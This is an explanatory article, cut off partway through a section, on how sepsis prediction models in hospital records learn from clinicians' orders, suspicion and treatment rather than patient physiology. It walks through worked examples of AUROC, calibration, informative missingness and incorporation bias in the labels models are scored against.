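# Clinical risk models that predict what doctors suspect, and how their use changes the outcomes they are scored against

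## What is a clinical risk model meant to tell a doctor?

A clinical risk model is a formula or learned model that turns a patient's record into an estimated probability of a future event, such as a cardiac arrest, a readmission or a death. Most US hospitals now run predictive software in their record systems, and its most common use is to estimate risks for inpatients. Sepsis is an obvious target because it is dangerous and treatable but easy to miss in its first hours.

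### Sepsis and the value of time

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. The infection can be pneumonia, a urinary infection or an infected wound. Singer, Deutschman and colleagues (2016), in *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)*, put hospital mortality above 10% for patients who meet their criteria for sepsis and above 40% for those with septic shock. Patients in septic shock need drugs to maintain their blood pressure and have a high level of lactate, a substance that tends to build up in the blood when the circulation fails. No single test can confirm sepsis, so clinicians infer it from a suspected infection together with signs of failing organs, such as low blood pressure, confusion, a falling platelet count, or a rise in creatinine as the kidneys fail.

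Counts of sepsis depend on how it is defined, and a model that predicts sepsis predicts what its builders chose to count as sepsis. *Global, regional, and national sepsis incidence and mortality, 1990–2021* (GBD 2021 Global Sepsis Collaborators, 2025) estimated 166 million cases and 21.4 million related deaths worldwide in 2021. An earlier estimate for 2017, repeated in the review *The Global Impact of Sepsis*, was 48.9 million cases and 11.0 million deaths. The pandemic explains only part of the gap, because the newer analysis estimated 128 million cases in 2019, before the pandemic. Its wider definition of sepsis accounts for much of the rest.

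Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics, often alongside intravenous fluids. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which issues the international guidelines, recommends giving antibiotics to patients with shock or probable sepsis, ideally within one hour of recognition. For patients with possible sepsis but no shock, it suggests a rapid investigation and, if the concern persists, antibiotics within three hours of the first suspicion. Both time limits start from a clinician's judgement, and *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* notes that physicians often disagree about how probable sepsis is in a given patient.

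The campaign rates the evidence for these limits as very low certainty. The best-known figures come from New York, which began requiring hospitals to follow sepsis protocols in 2013. *Time to treatment and mortality during mandated emergency care for sepsis* (Seymour, Gesten and colleagues, 2017) analysed 49,331 patients at 149 hospitals in the state and found that each additional hour before antibiotics was associated with 4% higher odds of dying in hospital. About 23% of the patients died, so 4% higher odds is roughly 0.7 percentage points per hour. *Adverse effects of delayed antimicrobial treatment and surgical source control*, which used data from forty German hospitals, found a smaller increase of 0.42% per hour. When it grouped 4,792 patients by delay, it found no significant difference between treatment in the first hour and treatment at any point up to six hours, but clear harm after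 six hours.

These studies did not randomise the delay before antibiotics, and doctors treat the sickest patients first. In Norwegian emergency departments, *Early diagnosis of sepsis in emergency departments, time to treatment* recorded 30-day mortality of 13.6% among patients who received antibiotics within an hour and 5.9% among those who received them after two to three hours. The first group was almost certainly sicker to begin with. Statistical adjustment removes some of this distortion, but we can only guess how much remains. A delay of many hours very probably increases deaths, but the benefit of treating patients twenty minutes sooner is much less certain.

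A warning can also shorten only part of the delay in sepsis care. In *The relationship between sepsis bundle delay intervals and in-hospital mortality*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) divide this delay into a recognition delay, from arrival to the orders for sepsis care, and a treatment delay, from those orders to the care itself. Their study covers 99 intensive-care patients at one Chinese hospital, too few to show much about mortality. In 53 of them, the treatment delay exceeded three hours. A better prediction of sepsis would not have shortened that delay, because someone had already ordered the care.

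### What goes into the model

An electronic health record is a list of entries, most with a time attached. Vital signs such as heart rate, temperature and blood pressure come from monitors and from nurses on their rounds. Laboratory results show what was in a blood or urine sample. Orders are instructions from clinicians, such as to take a blood culture (a sample that the laboratory incubates to see whether bacteria grow), measure lactate or start an antibiotic. Notes are free text in which staff describe the patient and their own reasoning. Billing codes identify the diagnoses for which the hospital charges, and coders usually assign them after the patient has gone home.

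A model can read a temperature of 39.5°C and an order for a blood culture equally easily from the same database, but the temperature describes the patient's body, while the order reflects what a clinician was thinking. A laboratory result reflects both, since the number describes the patient but exists only because somebody asked for the test.

Developers build a risk model from the records of past patients. They choose which information the model will use, called the inputs, and which recorded outcome it will predict, called the label. A label might be "met the criteria for sepsis during this stay". The simplest common design is logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability *p* between 0 and 1. Newer designs, such as neural networks, combine the inputs in more complicated ways but also produce a probability.

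During training, software computes an error for each past patient, typically −log(*p*) if the patient had the outcome and −log(1 − *p*) if not, where *p* is the probability the model gave. For a patient who developed sepsis, the error is 0.11 if the model gave a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gave 0.1. The software then adjusts the model's weights to make the average error over all patients as small as it can. This procedure doesn't account for what the doctor already knew, so an input that lowers the average error gains weight whether it tracks the illness or the staff's response.

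The model recalculates its score as new entries arrive. The hospital picks an alert threshold, and a score at or above it triggers a message to staff. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial product, produces a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and the University of Michigan's hospital set its threshold at six (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*).

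### Scoring the model on ten patients

Suppose a model gives ten patients the probabilities below, and the hospital sends an alert at 0.35 or higher. Four of the ten later have sepsis on their record.

| Patient | Predicted probability | Alert? | Sepsis recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | yes | yes |
| B | 0.70 | yes | yes |
| C | 0.60 | yes | no |
| D | 0.50 | yes | yes |
| E | 0.40 | yes | no |
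| F | 0.30 | no | no |
| G | 0.25 | no | yes |
| H | 0.20 | no | no |
| I | 0.15 | no | no |
| J | 0.10 | no | no |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. Here it flags A, B and D but misses G, so sensitivity is 3/4, or 75%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, which here is three of five, or 60%. Raising the threshold tends to increase positive predictive value but lower sensitivity. At 0.65 the model would flag only A and B, for a positive predictive value of 100% and a sensitivity of 50%. At 0.25 it would flag all four cases but also raise three false alarms. The choice of threshold depends on how many false alarms staff can tolerate before they stop paying attention. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which a positive predictive value of about 60% was a reasonable compromise.

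AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on choosing a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. *A tutorial on evaluating time-varying discrimination accuracy for survival models* (2017) explains that the area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Four patients with sepsis and six without make 24 pairs. A and B each outrank all six patients without sepsis, D outranks five and G outranks three, so the patient with sepsis ranks higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. This ability to rank patients is called discrimination.

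Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. The five highest predictions average 0.60, and three of those five patients had sepsis. The five lowest average 0.20, and one of those five had it. The model is well calibrated, as far as ten patients can show. If every probability were halved, the ranking would not change and AUROC would stay at 0.83, but the model would predict two cases where there were four. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) lists this insensitivity to rescaling as one of AUROC's advantages. It is an advantage for comparing rankings, but a serious gap for a doctor who wants to know whether the risk is 5% or 30%.

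Some scores take only two values. An alert is one example, and so is any yes/no fact in the record, such as whether anyone has ordered a blood culture. AUROC then reduces to a short formula. Let *s* be the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, which is the share of patients without the outcome whom the score leaves unflagged. Draw one patient with the outcome and one without:

- With probability *sc* the score flags the first and not the second, and the pair counts as 1.
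- With probability *s*(1 − *c*) it flags both, and with probability (1 − *s*)*c* it flags neither. These are ties, and each counts as ½.
- In the remaining pairs the order is wrong, and they count as 0.

The total is *sc* + ½[*s*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *s*)*c*], which simplifies to (*s* + *c*)/2. For a yes/no score, AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. In the table, the alert has a sensitivity of 3/4 and a specificity of 4/6, so its AUROC is 0.71. This is lower than 0.83 because the alert discards the ranking within each group.

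Sepsis is far rarer on a real ward than among the ten patients in the example, four of whom had it. Among the 77,582 hospital stays that Kamran and colleagues studied, 4.9% involved sepsis. If 100 of 2,000 patients have sepsis and the alert's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it flags 75 of the 100, but also a third of the other 1,900, which is 633 people. Positive predictive value falls from 60% to 11%, while AUROC stays the same.

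Published reports still rely heavily on AUROC. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, Singla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reviewed eight studies of sepsis models that update as data arrive. The AUROCs generally ranged from 0.83 to above 0.95, but the studies reported calibration seldom and inconsistently. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends that developers report AUROC together with a calibration plot and a measure of clinical utility, meaning evidence that decisions made with the model are better on average. Utility is the hardest of the three to show. AUROC, calibration, sensitivity and positive predictive value all compare a score with a label, and a model can do well on all four even if its predictions add nothing to what the doctor already knows.

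### The order of events

Whether the doctor learns anything depends on when the score rises. A typical case of sepsis in hospital runs in this order:

1. The patient's body changes. Heart rate and breathing quicken, and blood pressure may begin to sag.
2. A clinician suspects sepsis.
3. Orders follow, usually for blood cultures and a lactate test.
4. Treatment starts.
5. The patient meets the formal definition of sepsis, often when a laboratory result confirms that an organ is failing.
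6. The hospital records the outcome.

The second step, clinical recognition, is not recorded directly, so researchers use a recognition proxy, a time-stamped action such as the first order for a blood culture, a lactate test or an antibiotic. By that measure, recognition usually comes before the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. Kamran and colleagues found that in 84.8% of stays involving sepsis, at least one of these orders, or one for intravenous fluids, came before the sepsis criteria were met. The median order came 55 minutes before the criteria were met for antibiotics, 46 minutes for blood cultures and 43 minutes for lactate. A quarter of the antibiotic orders came more than eleven hours before. About 6% of the patients with sepsis had none of these orders on record.

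In a hypothetical case, a patient's heart rate starts to climb at 14:00. A doctor orders a blood culture and a lactate test at 15:00, a nurse starts antibiotics at 15:40, and the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis when a blood result comes back at 16:10. A study that counts back from 16:10 would credit a model that alerted at 15:30 with detecting sepsis forty minutes early, even though the doctor had ordered the tests half an hour before the alert. An alert at 14:20 could have changed the patient's care, because the doctor had not yet acted.

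An early warning adds information only if it comes before the doctor's suspicion or corrects it. A high score may prompt a doctor to re-examine a patient whose confusion everyone had attributed to dementia, and a reliable low score may spare another patient a course of antibiotics. An alert that repeats an existing suspicion can still serve as a reminder when treatment has stalled, but a timer attached to the order would do the same without a prediction.

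This sequence creates two problems. A model can learn to detect the clinician's suspicion instead of the illness, and once staff act on its warnings, their actions can change the outcome that evaluators score it against.

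## How does a doctor's suspicion get into the data a model reads?

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests, starts drugs and asks the nurses to check the patient more often, and each step leaves entries in the record. Care-process signals are entries that reflect what staff did or thought, as opposed to a measurement of the patient's body. A developer who trains a model on the whole record includes these signals, often without meaning to.

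### Orders and treatments

Doctors order a test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, when they think a patient may be having a heart attack. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* that a model can therefore learn to treat the order itself as a sign of a heart attack. It may then predict deaths well without giving a cardiologist any new information. A model can use an order for a blood culture as a sign of sepsis in the same way. An antibiotic prescription is a stronger sign, because the doctor must already think an infection is likely enough to treat.

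Orders for ordinary tests carry information too. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) used the records of 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals in 2005–06 to study who was alive three years later. For 233 of 272 types of test, having the test on record predicted whether a patient survived, after adjusting for age, sex and race. The odds of dying were 1.45 times as high for patients with a white blood cell count on file as for patients without one, whatever the count was. For 22 tests, patients who had the test were more likely to survive. Cholesterol was one of these, presumably because doctors order that test at routine check-ups of people who are fairly well.

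### The hour and the frequency of tests

Agniel and colleagues also compared how well each test's result and its timing predicted survival. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test of the same kind. For 174 types of test, the result, the timing or both improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. For 118 of those, timing predicted survival better than the result did.

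Patients with a normal white cell count can have worse survival than patients with an abnormal one, depending on when they were tested. Among patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% survived three years, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Survival was 78.9% for patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous one, far lower than for patients with an abnormal count whose last test was over a year before. Doctors seldom repeat a blood test within hours unless something worries them.

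Doctors' worry is only part of the explanation. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes how hospitals draw a lot of routine blood early in the morning so that results are ready for the ward round. A 4 am test is therefore partly a sign that the patient is in hospital. When Agniel and colleagues adjusted for this, the association shrank but did not disappear. Some blood values also follow a daily rhythm. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for white cells, creatinine and platelets, but the result was the better predictor for lactate, which is important in sepsis. The study also looked at three-year survival, which is a very different outcome from sepsis in the next few hours. It shows that timing carries a lot of information, but not how much a sepsis model gains from it.

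The amount of data recorded about a patient is also a signal. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Patients with severe, life-threatening disease (class 4 on the anaesthetists' rating scale) had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients (class 1).

### Tests that nobody ordered

If nobody orders a lactate test, the lactate field stays empty, and that gap is itself information about the patient. Statisticians call this informative missingness. In *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) say it arises because clinicians often measure what they suspect is abnormal, so the patients they test differ from those they don't.

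Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues (2023) report in *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* that, in their training data from a Boston emergency department, 51% of patients without sepsis never had a lactate test, compared with 1% of those with sepsis. Predicting sepsis for every patient who had the test would therefore have a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.51, which works out to an AUROC of 0.75 without using any lactate values. The researchers had deliberately added patients with low blood pressure who had received antibiotics, so their non-septic group looked sicker than usual. In an unselected department, the gap in testing is probably wider.

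Most learning software can't accept an empty field, so developers fill it with a value. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of four patients, two with lactates of 4.2 and 1.1 and two who weren't tested. If the missing results are stored as −1, an impossible value, the lactate column also shows which patients had the test ordered. Deleting a separate "lactate ordered" column then removes no information, because the model can still get it from the −1.

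Shahin and colleagues prove that when doctors decide whether to order a lactate test based on the level they expect to find, no statistical method can determine from the record alone how much of a prediction comes from the lactate level and how much from the decision to test. For example, the record would be the same whether every untested patient had a normal lactate or one in ten had a dangerously high one, but the answer would differ.

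Such signals also depend on local habits staying the same. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that starts judging nurses on whether they tick a box for routine checks. The nurses then tick it for everyone, so the box no longer distinguishes between patients. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, writes that deploying a model can alone cause such a change, once staff learn which entries affect the score.

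### Notes

A note can record a symptom, such as "three days of fever", or a judgement, such as "looks septic", and a model that reads the note will use both. Text is attractive in emergency departments because, as *Creating an automated trigger for sepsis clinical decision support* explains, patients there do not yet have the documented diagnoses and other structured data that exist on a ward. In *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing*, Brann, Sterling and colleagues (2024) trained a model on nurses' triage notes and other triage data from more than a million visits. Triage notes are generally written before the doctor's examination, so they are much better for early warning than a ward doctor's notes from the following day, but they still contain the nurse's impression.

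In *Behind the paper*, a blog post on their 2021 study, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues distinguish data that express a physician's expertise (notes, diagnoses, prescriptions) from data that represent the body directly, such as images and continuous monitoring. The distinction is useful but not strict, because someone had to order the scan, and Lasko and colleagues note that a powerful model can learn what it means that a chest X-ray came from one machine rather than another.

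### Why training rewards these signals

Including doctors' orders in the data greatly lowers the average error that training minimises. For example, if 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and doctors order blood cultures for 40 of those 50 and for 60 of the other 950, then 40% of patients with an order have sepsis, compared with about 1% of those without one.

A model could predict sepsis using only whether a doctor ordered a culture. It would flag 40 of the 50 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 0.80, and correctly leave 890 of the 950 others unflagged, a specificity of 0.94. Its AUROC would be about 0.87, which would look respectable in a published paper. But among the 900 patients without cultures, 10 have sepsis, and the model gives all 900 the same score, so its AUROC in that group is 0.5. The 100 patients with cultures also share one score, so the model can't rank them either and only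 reproduces the doctors' division of the ward into these two groups.

This failure doesn't show up in the training error. A model that ignores the culture order can at best give every patient the average risk of 5%, while one that uses it gives 40% to patients with an order and 1.1% (10/900) to those without.

| Patients | Number | Error per patient, order ignored | Error per patient, order used |
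|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, culture ordered | 40 | 3.00 | 0.92 |
| No sepsis, culture ordered | 60 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Sepsis, no culture | 10 | 3.00 | 4.50 |
| No sepsis, no culture | 890 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Average | 1,000 | 0.199 | 0.122 |

Using the order cuts the average error by more than a third, but it makes the predictions worse for the ten patients whom the doctors missed. Their estimated risk drops from 5% to 1.1%. An early warning is meant to help these patients, but they are only 1% of the total, so the improvements for other patients outweigh their larger errors in the average.

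Suppose a pattern in the vital signs appears in 5 of the 10 missed patients and in 89 of the 890 others without a culture order. Adding it to the model would raise the AUROC among patients without a culture order from 0.5 to 0.7, a real improvement, but would reduce the average error over all 1,000 patients by only about 0.005. Adding the culture order reduced that error by 0.076, about fifteen times as much.

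A model can use both, and a large enough model with enough data would. In practice, developers have limited data and often remove some inputs. Neural networks may also favor a yes/no order because it is such a simple input. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which neural networks relied on simple inputs and sometimes ignored more complex ones that predicted better.

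Yang and colleagues put the argument in general form. Assume that, among patients who look alike on the model's other inputs, the disease affects ordering only through the clinician's suspicion. Then

If sepsis affects what a doctor orders only by changing whether the doctor suspects it, then P(order | sepsis) − P(order | no sepsis) = [P(order | suspected) − P(order | not suspected)] × [P(suspected | sepsis) − P(suspected | no sepsis)]. The first bracket is the difference in the probability of an order when the doctor suspects sepsis and when the doctor does not. The second is the difference in the probability of suspicion between patients with and without sepsis.

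The left side measures how well the order separates sick patients from the rest, which is 0.80 − 0.06 = 0.74 in the example. The first bracket measures how much suspicion affects ordering, and the second measures how accurate the suspicion is. The first would be zero if a hospital took cultures from every patient, and the second would be zero if doctors only guessed. In either case, the order would not help a model identify sick patients. The more accurate doctors' suspicions are, the more a model's predictions improve from copying them.

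They also show that the fall in the lowest achievable error equals the information that the order adds about the outcome beyond the other inputs, regardless of where that information came from. Under the same assumption, a person who already knows the other inputs and the clinician's suspicion learns nothing more about the outcome from the model's score. This applies to the doctor who placed the order if she has taken in the rest of the chart. She may not have, so a real score can still be useful to her.

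### How far clinicians' actions alone can predict

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how well a model could predict outcomes from little except signs of doctors' suspicion. They used billing data from 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals between 2013 and 2018, all lasting more than a day. The data included itemised charges for things such as an electrocardiogram, two troponin tests, a pair of blood cultures or an aspirin tablet. These charges show which laboratory tests were run but not their results. The data didn't include vital signs or notes.

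They trained models on three sets of inputs: demographic data alone; demographic data plus facts known at admission, such as whether it was an emergency and the admitting doctor's specialty; and all of that plus every charge from the first calendar day. They then compared the model with the most inputs to published models that Google researchers and others had built from complete records, including vital signs, test results and notes.

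| Outcome | AUROC with first-day charges | AUROC with the full record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay (about a week or more) | 0.82 | 0.86 |

According to *Behind the paper*, the charge-based models had about 120 pieces of information per patient and the full-record models had about 217,000. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models built on full records may get much of their accuracy by "looking over" clinicians' shoulders. They also conclude that a new model should beat the charge-based models before anyone claims that it can guide a doctor's decisions.

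For deaths, an AUROC of 0.95 means that the model ranks 5 pairs of patients in 100 wrongly, and 0.89 means 11, about twice as many. The comparison is inexact because the full-record models came from two hospitals and different patients. They also had 24 hours of data, whereas the charge-based model had only half an hour for someone who arrived at 11.30 pm. That disadvantage suggests that clinicians' actions predict even better than the table shows. However, the simpler models with only demographic and admission data already achieved most of the predictive accuracy, and some of those data, such as age, don't reflect a doctor's suspicion. Some charges also reflect routine practice rather than a particular worry.

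The larger gap in the argument is that the study can't show which inputs the full-record models relied on. It shows that doctors' actions alone are enough for most of the accuracy, but a full record contains both orders and physiology, and two models may reach similar scores using different inputs. The study is a strong reason to demand evidence from developers, but it doesn't show that any particular model relies on doctors' orders.

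The model trained on all patients did worse on heart-attack patients than a model trained on heart-attack patients alone, which fits the authors' explanation. They interpret this to mean that the same action means different things in different contexts, so a model that infers a doctor's thinking from charges does better once the diagnosis is settled. They also describe how such a model could mislead a doctor. She orders a test for a condition with a poor prognosis, the result is normal, and she rules the condition out. The risk score stays high because she ordered the test, so she starts looking for a danger that the model inferred from her own order.

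### The awareness deadlock

The opposite mistake, which Prasad and colleagues call an awareness deadlock, is worse. A patient arrives with sepsis but vague symptoms, and no one suspects it, so no one orders a lactate test. With no abnormal results in the data, the model gives a low score. The low score reassures the doctor, who puts off the tests that would have revealed the illness. The score then stays low, and the hospital is worse off than it would be without the model.

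Prasad and colleagues give the example of a sepsis model for emergency departments by Delahanty and colleagues, with a reported AUROC of 0.93 to 0.97. Its developers replaced every missing value with −9,999 because, in their experience, extreme values performed better than other ways of filling the gaps. High lactate is the warning sign, so Prasad and colleagues describe −9,999 as an impossibly reassuring result that the model received whenever clinicians were not worried enough to test. Whether a model treats the number that way depends on its type. In a logistic regression, such an extreme number could dominate the score. A model made of decision trees, which sort patients by thresholds, can put the −9,999s on their own branch and learn the risk of untested patients. But that risk is low on average, as in the culture example, because doctors test most of the patients who are ill.

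Prasad and colleagues cite a review of 107 prediction algorithms, none of which had accounted for the fact that whether an observation is present is not random. They responded by building triage models that need no test results.

Data from an intensive care unit in Bern have since provided evidence for half of the loop. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) logged every prediction of a model used there to warn of circulatory and respiratory failure. Among patients who went on to deteriorate within eight hours, the predicted risk fell as the time since the last laboratory test grew from under 2 hours to over 22. Staff at the bedside could not have noticed this pattern, because they see no alarm both when a patient is stable and when the model misses one who is deteriorating.

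The other half, in which a doctor decides not to test because the score is low, remains a conjecture, and Prasad and colleagues call it a theoretical risk. In Bern, laboratory testing increased after the model raised an alert, which suggests that staff took some notice of it, but this is only weak evidence that they test less when there is no alert.

### Why this is different from ordinary leakage

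Machine-learning researchers already check for a better-known fault, in which a model trains on information that would not yet exist when the prediction is made. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used only such information, diagnostic billing codes, to predict death in hospital across 422,534 admissions to a Boston hospital. Three types of model each reached an AUROC of about 0.97, better than published models that used far more of the record.

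The most predictive codes included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. Coders finalise the codes after the patient has left or died, so a prediction based on them would come too late for a doctor to use. The database's documentation warns against using the codes to predict an outcome of the same admission, but Ramadan and colleagues found that 37 of 92 published studies predicting such outcomes with this database or its predecessor had done so.

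Developers can fix this fault by reconstructing what the record contained at the time of each prediction and giving the model only that data. This removes the discharge codes and the false accuracy they produced, but it doesn't remove culture orders. If a doctor orders a culture at 15:00 and the model runs at 15:30, the order is already in the record with a correct timestamp, and the model can properly use it. The resulting gain in accuracy is real and will persist when the hospital starts using the model, but not for patients whose illness nobody suspects.

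Yang and colleagues separate four problems that the word "leakage" tends to run together.

| Problem | Example | Does restricting the model to what was visible at the time solve it? | What Yang and colleagues ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later information reaches an earlier prediction | Discharge codes, notes written afterwards | Yes | Freeze the record at the time of prediction |
| Clinicians' judgement reaches the inputs | An unplanned lactate test, more frequent observations | No | Trace where inputs come from and test the model before clinical recognition |
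| Clinicians' judgement shapes the label | The first antibiotic as the time of the event | No | State what the label means and how staff confirm it |
| Treatment changes the outcome | Deaths after early antibiotics | No | State that the prediction assumes the care patients received, and study treatment effects separately |

Whether a culture order counts as label leakage depends on the model's intended use, if leakage is defined broadly as information that inflates accuracy beyond what that use allows. Lasko and colleagues observe that human experts routinely rely on the care process. A radiologist, for example, wants to know who ordered the film and why. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest that models built on clinicians' actions could help a hospital plan its staffing, and a culture order is a good input for that purpose. It becomes a fault when the hospital buys the model to warn of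 sepsis before doctors suspect it.

Removing the orders from the inputs does not fully fix that problem. Yang and colleagues point out that suspicion also changes how often nurses take a patient's temperature or blood pressure, so the timing of those measurements can still reflect the doctor's suspicion. Discharge codes can carry similar traces. A superficial injury to the cornea was among the most useful codes for one model in the discharge-code study, even though such an injury is rarely life-threatening. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians document it when the patient has nothing more urgent wrong.

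## How do suspicion and treatment shape the outcome a model is trained on?

A model whose inputs exclude all orders, prescriptions and notes can still be trained on a label built from those orders. *Machine Learning Models for Analysis of Vital Signs Dynamics* (2019) describes a sepsis model that uses only three routinely collected measurements. Its label is the attending physician's decision to start antibiotics, which the model predicts four hours ahead. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* (Taparugssanagorn, Särestöniemi and colleagues, 2026) compares neural networks on a public dataset of 40,336 intensive-care patients. The inputs were only vital signs, laboratory results and demographic data, but the sepsis label supplied with the dataset still required evidence that somebody suspected an infection.

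Developers build labels this way because no single test confirms sepsis. The formal definition describes a process in the body that no field in the medical record captures. Someone has to translate that definition into a rule a computer can apply, and the four rules US researchers and hospitals use most often all depend on what clinicians did.

### Four ways to count a case

Sepsis-3, the 2016 consensus definition, requires an infection and failing organs. *Assessment of Clinical Criteria for Sepsis* (Seymour, Liu and colleagues, 2016) set out how to find such patients in hospital records. It counted an infection as suspected if staff both took a culture of blood or another body fluid and gave antibiotics. The culture had to follow within 24 hours if the antibiotic came first, and the antibiotic within 72 hours if the culture came first. Organ failure means a rise of at least two points in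 the SOFA score at some time between 48 hours before the suspicion and 24 hours after it. The score grades the lungs, clotting, liver, circulation, consciousness and kidneys, and an organ that nobody tested counts as normal.

This rule suited its original purpose of picking out the sickest patients among those doctors already suspected of having an infection. When a developer uses it as the label for an early-warning model, a patient counts as having the disease only if a doctor suspected an infection.

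The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) needed a rule for counting sepsis cases nationally. In *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals Using Clinical vs Claims Data*, Rhee, Dantes and colleagues (2017) required a blood culture, whatever its result, and at least four days of new antibiotics, or fewer if the patient died or left for a hospice or another hospital first. The patient also had to have at least one of six signs of organ failure within two days of the culture. Two of the signs are the start of a treatment, either a drug to raise blood pressure or mechanical ventilation. The other four are abnormal results for creatinine, bilirubin, platelets or lactate. Missing results again count as normal, because Rhee and colleagues presumed that clinicians had decided not to order the tests.

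Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, uses a measure called SEP-1 to audit whether hospitals deliver sepsis care on time. *The impact of laboratory data missingness on sepsis diagnosis timeliness* (Lam, Boussina and colleagues, 2024) describes two events that start the time limit for care. The first is a clinician's diagnosis of severe sepsis or septic shock. The second is the occurrence, within six hours, of a suspected infection, a failing organ and at least two general signs of inflammation (an abnormal temperature, heart rate, breathing rate or white cell count).

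For a diagnosis to get a billing code, a doctor has to write it down and a coder has to record it. Thomas-Rüddel, Rose and colleagues (2025), in *Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis*, had physicians review charts from ten German hospitals and found 1,310 cases of severe sepsis, an older term for sepsis with organ failure. Only 30.7% of these cases had the right code. The share was 56.2% when the chart mentioned sepsis by name and 5.5% when it didn't.

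| Label | Evidence of infection | Evidence of organ failure | If nobody suspects sepsis or infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, applied to records | Culture and antibiotic, both ordered by staff | Change in SOFA score, from tests, observations and some treatments | Not a case |
| CDC surveillance definition | Blood culture and, usually, four days of antibiotics | Test results, a blood-pressure drug or a ventilator | Not a case |
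| SEP-1 | A clinician's suspicion or diagnosis | Vital signs, test results or a ventilator | Not a case |
| Billing codes | Written diagnosis, then a code | Written diagnosis, then a code | Very rarely a case |

In the first three rows, a patient can have failing kidneys and falling blood pressure and still count as free of sepsis if no one suspected an infection. If someone first suspects one on the third day, the patient may become a case that day.

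Nobody knows how many such patients there are, because chart reviews miss some of them too. When physicians reviewed 510 charts for Rhee and colleagues, the CDC rule found 69.7% of the cases they identified, and billing codes found 32.3%. But the reviewers called an infection definite only if a culture or an image supported it, and possible only if the care team had presumed and treated one. They therefore could not count a patient whom the team never cultured, scanned or treated as a missed case.

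A label based on organ failure alone, without evidence that clinicians suspected infection, would count many patients with bleeding, heart failure or dehydration as septic, because these conditions can damage the same organs as sepsis. The clinician's judgement is often the best evidence of infection in the record, but a label that relies on it misses the septic patients whom clinicians overlook.

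### Incorporation bias

In studies of diagnostic tests, incorporation bias occurs when the test being evaluated is part of the standard it is judged against. The test then agrees with the standard partly because it helped define that standard.

In the earlier example of a ward with 1,000 patients, 50 had sepsis, and doctors ordered cultures for 40 of them and for 60 of the other 950. Suppose the 40 also received antibiotics and met the rule for organ failure, while the 60 did not. Under Sepsis-3, the ward has 40 cases, and the ten patients the doctors missed count as healthy. The table shows how three yes/no alerts score against the patients' true condition and against the Sepsis-3 label.

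| Patients the alert flags | AUROC, true sepsis | AUROC, label | Positive predictive value, true sepsis | Positive predictive value, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 with a culture order | 0.87 | 0.97 | 40% | 40% |
| Only the 40 recognised cases | 0.90 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| All 50 cases | 1.00 | 0.99 | 100% | 80% |

The culture order looks much more predictive than it is because patients can't be counted as cases without one. Removing the order from the inputs eliminates the alert in the first row, but it doesn't correct the comparison between the other two. An alert that finds every patient with sepsis scores worse than one that misses the same patients the doctors missed, because its warnings about those ten patients, the most valuable it gives, count as false alarms. Training has the same fault, because giving any of those ten a high probability increases the model's measured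 error.

Models are often trained only on data from before the onset of sepsis, so that they can't use the criteria that define it as predictors. This gives limited protection when onset is defined as organ failure, because the culture and the antibiotic have often been in the record for some time by then, as Kamran and colleagues found in most of the stays they examined.

### Treatment seven hours before onset

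In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) asked whether the Sepsis-3 onset falls at a time that matters for treatment. They wrote vignettes from eight real cases of sepsis and asked 153 clinicians at three medical centres when they would start antibiotics. On average, the clinicians chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours).

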